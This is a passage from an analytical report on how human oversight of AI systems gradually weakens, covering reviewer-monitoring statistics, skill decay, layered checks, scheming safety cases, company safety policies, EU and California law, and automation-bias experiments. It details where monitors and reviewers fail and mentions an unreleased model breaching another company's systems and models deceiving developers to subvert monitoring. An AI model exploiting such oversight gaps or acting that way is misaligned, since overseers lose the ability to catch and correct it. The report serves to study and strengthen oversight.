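A cumulative-sum test is faster because it adds up small shortfalls:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + d(t) − 1.5), starting from S(0) = 0

Here d(t) is the shortfall in month t, which is 90 minus the number of errors caught. The company subtracts an allowance of 1.5 from each shortfall, adds the result to the running total S, and never lets the total go below zero. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds 15. Ignoring noise, this happens in month 7:

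| Month | Errors caught | Shortfall | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 88 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 87 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 86 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 84 | 6 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 83 | 7 | 5.5 | 18 |

The allowance keeps ordinary noise from building up into an alarm. The floor at zero prevents a run of good months from hiding a later decline. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best allowance is half the size of the lasting change to be detected. A common default is half a standard deviation, which is 1.5 here, so the test is best at detecting a lasting drop of 3.

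The two-month gain over the fixed alarm is modest, and with real noise either alarm could go off earlier or later. The difference is much larger when the decline is small and then stops. If the reviewers slipped to 87 and stayed there, the fixed alarm would take about 44 months on average to go off, and the cumulative test about 10. The cumulative test also gives fewer false alarms. With normally distributed noise and no decline, it would go off about once in 930 months, and the fixed alarm about once in 740.

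Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, explains that factories have long used cumulative-sum tests, mainly to detect gradual shifts. Hospitals can use them to monitor surgeons. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, argue that pooling a surgeon's results over time can delay the discovery that the surgeon is getting worse. In their simulations, a cumulative-sum test adjusted for patients' risk detected changes better than a widely used alternative. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* describes monitoring each surgeon with charts that staff update after every operation, instead of with a yearly assessment.

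A company may never find out which errors its reviewers missed, unlike a hospital, which usually finds out whether an operation went badly. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, the company has to plant some. Other industries run similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows. But people behave differently when they suspect a test, so *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* predicts that such tests will overstate how much reviewers catch in normal work.

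Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add that the company must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Small tests are imprecise. In their example, 100 faulty and 100 clean cases are enough to show that reviewers fall far short of a demanding target, but too few to detect one period's loss of skill.

The company also has to choose the baseline early and keep it. If it had started testing in month 6, when the reviewers' score had already fallen to 84, the fixed alarm would not have gone off until the score reached 75 in month 15. Some requests to reset the baseline will be reasonable, for instance because the software has changed and the old planted errors no longer resemble real ones. But if the company agrees every time, it is back to comparing each month with the last.

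### Responders who have changed too

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Procedure required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to notify his superiors of an attack. He correctly judged it a false alarm; the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* uses the case to argue for keeping people in control of weapons. The incident also shows how much can depend on a responder who doesn't automatically trust the system's warning.

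Gradual erosion can remove the responder's independence while leaving the responder in place. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors, and decides how much to spend on keeping its people in practice. As the checker improves, additional human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for it. If the checker then fails, the people are out of practice.

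| Share of errors detected in the simulation | Weaker checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Ten periods into the failure | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The organisation in this model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of its errors. Over a long history that includes checker failures, it misses an average of 8.8% of errors with the better checker and 15.0% with the weaker one. Buying the better checker is a good decision on average, even though it leaves the organisation very vulnerable when the checker first fails. These results come from chosen parameters, so they show what could happen under reasonable management, not how common it is. There is some real-world evidence of weaker unaided performance. In one study, doctors' detection rates in colonoscopies without AI fell after AI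 assistance became routine, although the study could not isolate loss of skill as the cause.

An organisation can't rely on retraining people after the checker has failed. Suppose people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To have enough skill left in the fourth period, they must start with about 1.37 times the minimum (1/0.9³). If they start with exactly the minimum, they fall below it in the second period.

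Skilled responders may still be too slow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recounts an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. The delay would be much longer if many alarms went off at once. Staff at Anthropic review about 50 flagged records a week, and at that rate 5,000 would take almost two years. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but it is unclear whether that would be fast enough.

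Shutdown and containment plans also go out of date. A plan may rely on staff knowing what the agents are working on and noticing if a problem spreads. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that staff could stop being able to do this once agents run the whole research process, from choosing directions to approving decisions.

### Three layers that weaken together

Companies often combine several checks so that one can catch what another misses. If three independent checks each catch 90% of errors, 0.1% of errors get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If each check's catch rate falls to 70%, 2.7% get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027), which is 27 times as many.

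| Each check catches | All three miss | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8% | 8 times |
| 70% | 2.7% | 27 times |

Each check's manager would see its misses triple, and might accept this because two other checks remain. If all three managers reason this way, nobody is responsible for the combined miss rate. Restoring one check to a 90% detection rate would help, but the combined miss rate would still be 0.9%, nine times the original.

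Testing the whole system by trying to get errors past all three checks may not reveal the decline. If each check now catches only 80% of errors, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 45% chance of seeing every one of them caught. The company could then conclude that its defences are sound when it is missing eight times as many errors as before. Testing each check separately would show the change much sooner. The true figures would probably be worse, because real checks often share a weakness and miss the same errors.

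### Oversight assumed in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm by "scheming", meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally good at concealment to cause such harm.

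Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) that DeepMind had assumed this oversight would work without showing that it did. DeepMind's paper labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither a formal threat model nor any worked examples. The paper also didn't specify who would review the model's work, who could approve it, or how quickly someone would intervene. The reviewers cite Knight Capital as a counter-example to the premise. The trading firm lost more than $460 million in 2012, without anyone concealing anything, after a faulty software release sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

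Even if the oversight was adequate at first, the reviewers doubt that it would stay adequate as AI output and people's trust in that output grow. They call this decline organisational drift and consider it highly plausible without strong countermeasures, even if the AI system behaves as intended. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement of what has happened at DeepMind.

The objection shows a gap in the published argument, but it does not show that DeepMind's oversight was poor. The six reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. DeepMind had acknowledged that oversight might be weaker for AI than for people, and that economic incentives could weaken it. Barrett and colleagues suggest filling the gap with evidence of how well reviewers and monitors perform in realistic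 conditions. Given the drift they describe, a company would need to collect that evidence more than once.

### What attack defences still contribute

Most of these defences are also useful against slow change. The log that lets an investigator trace an attack can also show that reviewers are spending less time on each decision or have almost stopped refusing requests. Requiring approval before an agent changes the customer database limits the damage a hijacked agent can do and stops staff from handing over that decision without noticing.

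Shutdown powers are useful even where people have lost skills. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation needs less human skill in reserve, or none, if it can safely delay a decision or suspend a service. It can also become more cautious when its checker fails. In their simulation, when people accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the share of errors they detect at the start of a failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without extra training. But the extra caution also holds back more good work, which a hospital or payment company may not be able to do for long.

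| Defence | Does it transfer to gradual erosion? |
|---|---|
| Logs | Yes, if the company keeps them long enough and someone looks for trends |
| Access limits | Yes, if loosening a limit requires an explicit decision and leaves a record |
| Shutdown powers | Yes, if the organisation can manage without the system for as long as recovery takes |
| Red-team tests | Partly: they need to include human reviewers and use the same standard each time |
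| Incident reports | Partly: near misses may reveal a pattern, but much erosion produces no incident |
| Alarms for sudden changes | No, unless the company adds a fixed baseline or a cumulative test |
| Finding and removing the culprit | No, because there isn't one |

Even the defences that carry over to slow change depend on people continuing to use them. An access limit does little if staff grant every request for an exception, and people with the power to shut a system down may not dare to do so once the business depends on it.

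Keeping longer records also creates privacy risks, because a company may need detailed histories of people's conversations and decisions to find slow changes in how they use or review AI. Li and colleagues therefore recommend collecting as little data as possible, asking for consent and limiting how long companies keep the data. Those limits will sometimes conflict with the need for a baseline from several years ago. A company could reduce the conflict by keeping monthly totals and deleting the individual records, but it could not then go back to those records to answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time.

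## What current laws and company safety policies cover

Laws and company policies could require companies to look for a slow decline in oversight even when they have no commercial reason to. Whether they do depends on what triggers each rule. At the invented company whose reviewers catch one fewer planted error each month, the reviewers catch 78 errors out of 100 after a year, down from 90, but no customer has been harmed and the AI system has not changed. Very few current rules would require the company to act at this point, and none would clearly require it to measure its reviewers' performance in the first place.

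### Capability thresholds

Most companies that build advanced AI models publish safety policies, usually based on capability thresholds. One common threshold is the point at which a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The companies test new models against these thresholds and add safeguards if a model reaches one. Some also promise to halt deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready.

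METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine companies used capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Naver and xAI also listed loss of control, and Google DeepMind listed harmful manipulation and misalignment. No company listed a decline in the people who oversee AI.

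Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. They are a reasonable way to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they don't measure whether the company's existing safeguards are getting weaker.

Thresholds do work when the danger comes from a new ability. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections as a result. The reviewers in the example would never trigger such a response, because their model has not changed.

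### OpenAI's criteria for risks worth tracking

Companies can also exclude slow harms earlier, when they decide which risks to measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It must also be new compared with what was possible without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people either feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

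Gradual erosion of oversight does not meet the last criterion while people can still reverse it. It would qualify only once they no longer could, and by then a safeguard would be of little use.

OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, which is closer to the problem. A model reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI says it is concerned that its oversight practices would then be insufficient to identify and reduce new risks. But the threshold measures the speed of research rather than the state of oversight. If research became three times as fast and staff stopped understanding the results, the company would still be below the fivefold speed threshold. The lower "High" level requires only stronger security controls.

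OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework. It did so because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level, and because another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and extended its automated monitoring, which now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

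This response was costly and fairly quick, and it shows that a threshold and an incident can prompt a large company to act. Nothing comparable would have led it to act if its staff had simply become worse at judging alerts. The announcement includes no measure of how well staff judge them.

### Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on single events. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk remaining after safeguards and describe noteworthy changes to those safeguards since the previous report. If Anthropic stopped a type of human review, it should say so in its next report.

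One threshold covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, that people rely on heavily, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. A company could therefore cross it partly by handing more work to AI. A Risk Report must also cover any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

These provisions come closest, in the three companies' policies, to a rule against the gradual erosion of oversight. But they cover only changes in what the company does, so if the same number of people follow the same procedure with less attention, the company has no change to report. An outside firm reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but it checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

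Other provisions depend on how a new model's risk compares with that of earlier models. Anthropic can leave an unreleased model out of a Risk Report unless the model's risks "significantly exceed" those of models in a previous report. The company uses a similar comparison to decide whether it must publish a separate analysis between reports. These comparisons save staff from repeating the same work for every small update, but the level of risk used as the baseline can gradually rise.

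Suppose "significantly" means by more than 20%, and each new model is 15% riskier than the last. A company that compared each model only with the previous one would never have to write a new analysis, even though the risk would double after five models (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01).

Anthropic's rule is better than this because it compares new models with ones whose risks the company has already analysed. In the example, the second new model would be 32% riskier than the last one analysed, so the company would have to examine it. That model then becomes part of the new baseline. For the separate analyses, even a discussion in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, is enough to raise the baseline. The regular Risk Reports should limit the drift because they have to assess risk in absolute terms, but only if their writers don't treat the level in the previous report as acceptable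 merely because nothing went wrong.

Comparing new models with a fixed baseline avoids this problem. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than that one. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it did this because it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and the judgement was more subjective than the company would like.

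Experience with earlier models can also mislead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites this experience as one of four arguments that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour. It is evidence, but the number of problems people find depends partly on how well they look. As oversight declines, they find fewer problems, and the record appears to improve.

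### A threshold that was hard to date

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two alternative tests. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is met if the company observes or expects two years' progress in one year, plausibly in large part because of automation. If models normally improved 9-fold a year by some measure of effective scale, two years' progress would be about an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

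In February 2026, the policy's baseline for this test was the rate of progress between 2018 and 2024. The July version uses the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, as well as the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. The company had reasons for the changes and acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. But the expected rate is an estimate, and it will become harder to check as fewer researchers work without AI.

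The July version also makes clear that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. This makes sense for a threshold designed to detect runaway self-improvement, but it means a company could rely more and more on AI for its research without passing the second test, if progress stayed steady.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The company had also acknowledged that it noticed a previous significant acceleration only afterwards.

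Outsiders could not settle the date either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

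If experts with private data can't agree on when research became twice as fast, they would probably find it even harder to say when human understanding declined, and no company has set a threshold for that. Anthropic warns in its filing that, as it uses AI to speed up its work, it may lose sight of some processes in a way that makes them hard for any group of people to understand and control. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour by staff or AI systems. This should help to catch a saboteur, but people will still have to judge whether the analysis is right.

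### Promises that depend on competitors

Company policies are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

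Here, the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe has affected a safety policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, considers the change defensible on balance. It argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. That is probably right, but it means that outsiders can't rely on company policies to resist the pressure.

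A different kind of policy would start from what people allow an AI system to do. Stix and colleagues recommend that organisations review where they use a system, what tools and other means of acting it has, and what permissions they give it. They also recommend weighing the benefits of each wider permission against the loss of oversight. In the invented payment team, this rule would have applied in April, when the engineers let the agent edit most files without approval. Stix and colleagues accept that economic pressure could also weaken these limits over time.

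### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

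These duties continue while the system is in use, so in principle they cover a slow decline in oversight. A hospital whose overseers had lost the competence to spot errors could be breaking the law before any patient was harmed. But neither article requires anyone to test how many errors the overseers catch. Providers must monitor how their systems perform after sale, but this differs from monitoring the people who check them. The organisations that use the systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short to reveal a decline over several years. The duty to report serious incidents begins only after an event such as a death or serious damage to property. A slow decline would therefore probably be found only if a regulator or the organisation itself looked for it.

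Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers a limited range of high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, border control and AI in medical devices. It does not normally cover a coding agent that maintains a retailer's payment software.

The duty was meant to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The most explicit legal requirement for human oversight of AI is therefore not yet in force as of December 2026.

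### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and coding agents. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models and that can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. The effect may come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

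Because the legal definition ties the risk to a model, the law can hold one provider responsible. This approach works poorly for a loss of oversight that builds up across thousands of companies, each using several models. The phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to include such a loss, but someone would still have to trace it to the capabilities of particular models.

The EU's Code of Practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of loss of control, described earlier, doesn't require a sudden event.

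The measurements are again mainly about the model. METR quotes the Code's requirement that companies sort each risk into measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". Companies may add other suitable metrics, so they could include their reviewers' detection rate, but they don't have to. Signatories also have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if their reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. A sharp fall in the detection rate could trigger an earlier update, if the company had measured it.

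Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model before any incident occurs, either when a provider's documents don't settle whether it complies or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

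The Commission could therefore investigate a slow decline in human oversight on its own initiative, but it would need some reason to suspect one. Its powers over models that a company uses only internally are less clear, since the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more clearly. Large developers of advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must include thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal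 use.

Companies must provide these summaries even if no incident has occurred. But the law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". The gradual loss of oversight is not a single incident, so a company would have to mention it only if it made such an incident materially more likely, for instance because the company was relying on its staff to notice a dangerous action and they had stopped checking. The law doesn't require the company to test whether its staff would still notice one.

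SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, when the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This requirement is valuable because it covers a warning sign before anyone is harmed. But it does not apply when oversight weakens without deception, for example because staff approve requests without reading them.

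### Proposals in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval is a strong check on a new product, but it applies at release, and the people overseeing the model may get worse at it over the following years.

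The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to requiring continuing measurement. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe changes between releases. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would require measuring them repeatedly. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. The draft would do more against gradual erosion if the evaluators also had to test the people and monitors overseeing the models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also proposes evaluators inside companies and limits on speed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so these ideas have some support within the industry.

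### Green's criticism of oversight duties

A legal duty of human oversight can hide a decline in actual oversight. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded from experimental research that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and training and explanations don't reliably solve the problem.

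Green argues that such duties are therefore harmful as well as ineffective, because they make it seem safe to use an algorithm that might otherwise be unacceptable, and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for its mistakes to the official who was supposed to catch them. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works before using it. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm.

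Defenders reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve people. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that people can also keep a service running when a machine fails, explain a decision to the person it affects, and treat that person with dignity. Lawmakers should decide which of these roles they want someone to fill and give that person the means to fill it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Laux argues for building distrust into the rules, for instance by limiting overseers' terms and having more than one person decide. A defender of the EU Act can add that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a reviewer who can't check the system doesn't satisfy it.

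The defenders are right that a person with no legal authority to stop a system is in a worse position than one who has it. But their replies don't answer Green's main objection, because "effective" means little in practice until someone measures it. To deal with gradual erosion, Green's own remedy would also have to require the agency to repeat the test after adopting the algorithm.

### What would trigger each rule

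| Instrument | Trigger | Does slow erosion set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model reaches a capability threshold | No |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A capability or usage threshold; a model much riskier than those already analysed; a report every three to six months | Partly: greater reliance on AI and changed safeguards count, but fading attention doesn't |
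| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system, from December 2027 at the earliest | In principle, but nobody has to measure it |
| EU AI Act, incident reports | A serious incident | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A risk tier; a six-monthly update; weaker reasons for accepting a risk | Only if the company chooses to measure its reviewers |
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Doubts about compliance, or a suspected systemic risk | Possibly: no incident is necessary, but the Commission needs a reason to look |
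| SB 53, incident reports | A critical safety incident | No |
| SB 53, internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Only if it makes a single catastrophic incident more likely |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Government evaluation of a model | Unlikely |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | The release of an advanced model | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators' continuing work; growth in capabilities | Possibly, if the evaluators also test human oversight |

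## Experiments on people who review AI actions

Almost no rules require companies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, but experiments can measure this directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled test in which most of the 1,053 people supervising a coding agent approved a clearly dangerous command. Other trials help explain why, and a few have tested ways to make reviewers better.

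### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before running each command. Anthropic wanted to replace most of these prompts with an automated classifier that allows safe commands and blocks risky ones. To compare the two approaches, it hired professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

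Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

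| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both people and the check would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 using the check alone, so the people added almost nothing. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If people and the check had failed independently, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. This is a correlated failure, in which several safeguards fail on the same case because they share a weakness. Perhaps both missed some commands because they looked harmless.

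The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat.

### Limits of Anthropic's test

With this many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. There are two more serious reasons for doubt. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to support a change in its default settings. It also did not report how many safe commands the check blocked in the test, so the 89% is not enough to judge how well the check distinguishes safe commands from dangerous ones.

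The testers were not protecting their own code. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. Three others gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias had experts doing work that suited them. Engineers guarding their own company's database might therefore refuse far more than 13.6%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

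The test also covered only yes-or-no decisions on single commands. People may be more careful with larger decisions. In ordinary use, they approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The decline within sessions is harder to interpret than the overall result. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear. Testers who approve everything quickly may see more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

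The permission prompt still fails as a safeguard for people in the testers' position. But the test compared a classifier with only one, rather poor, way of using human judgement. It can't show how well people would do with fewer decisions, more time and a stake in the outcome.

### Automation bias in trained doctors

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. Experiments on doctors are a harder test of the bias than experiments on paid testers, because doctors have a great deal of relevant knowledge and a strong professional reason to use it.

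*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

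Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole effect came from the three cases with planted errors, the gap in those cases would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong answer may have been even larger.

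The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from flawed AI advice. However, every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed advice left them worse off than no advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real products may be wrong less often, so these figures don't predict error rates in hospitals. But they do suggest that expertise only partly protects people from wrong suggestions, which is worrying if expertise is declining.

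### Long sessions and rare targets

Errors were common in both medical experiments, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command. The testers may have done worse in longer sessions because they became tired or bored, which psychologists call a decline in vigilance. Or they may have learned from dozens of safe prompts that the next one would probably be safe too. The test can't separate these explanations, because the longer testers spent looking at prompts, the more safe ones they had seen.

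A standard model of detection shows why rarity matters even for someone who never gets tired. Suppose that each command gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which averages 0 for safe commands and 2 for dangerous ones. Both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses any command whose impression is above a cutoff. If a share p of the commands is dangerous, the cutoff that produces the fewest mistakes is:

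cutoff = 1 + ln((1 − p) / p) / 2

| Dangerous commands | Best cutoff | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's ability to tell safe from dangerous commands is the same in every row. When dangerous commands are rare, a suspicious-looking command is usually a false alarm, so the reviewer makes fewer mistakes overall by trusting the agent more. As an AI system improves, its overseer can therefore become less likely to catch the remaining errors.

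The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing a dangerous command is instead 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the best cutoff when 1 in 100 commands is dangerous returns to 1.0, and the reviewer again catches 84% of them. The reviewer also refuses 16% of safe commands, which few companies would tolerate from a person handling hundreds of prompts. Anthropic's testers had little reason to refuse that many. The numbers in the model are invented, and none of the experiments here varied how common the errors were, so they can't show how much of the testers' poor performance came from the errors being rare.

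### Trials of learning with AI help

Even an alert reviewer needs to know what correct work looks like. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire that knowledge when AI helps them with the work. The 52 participants regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

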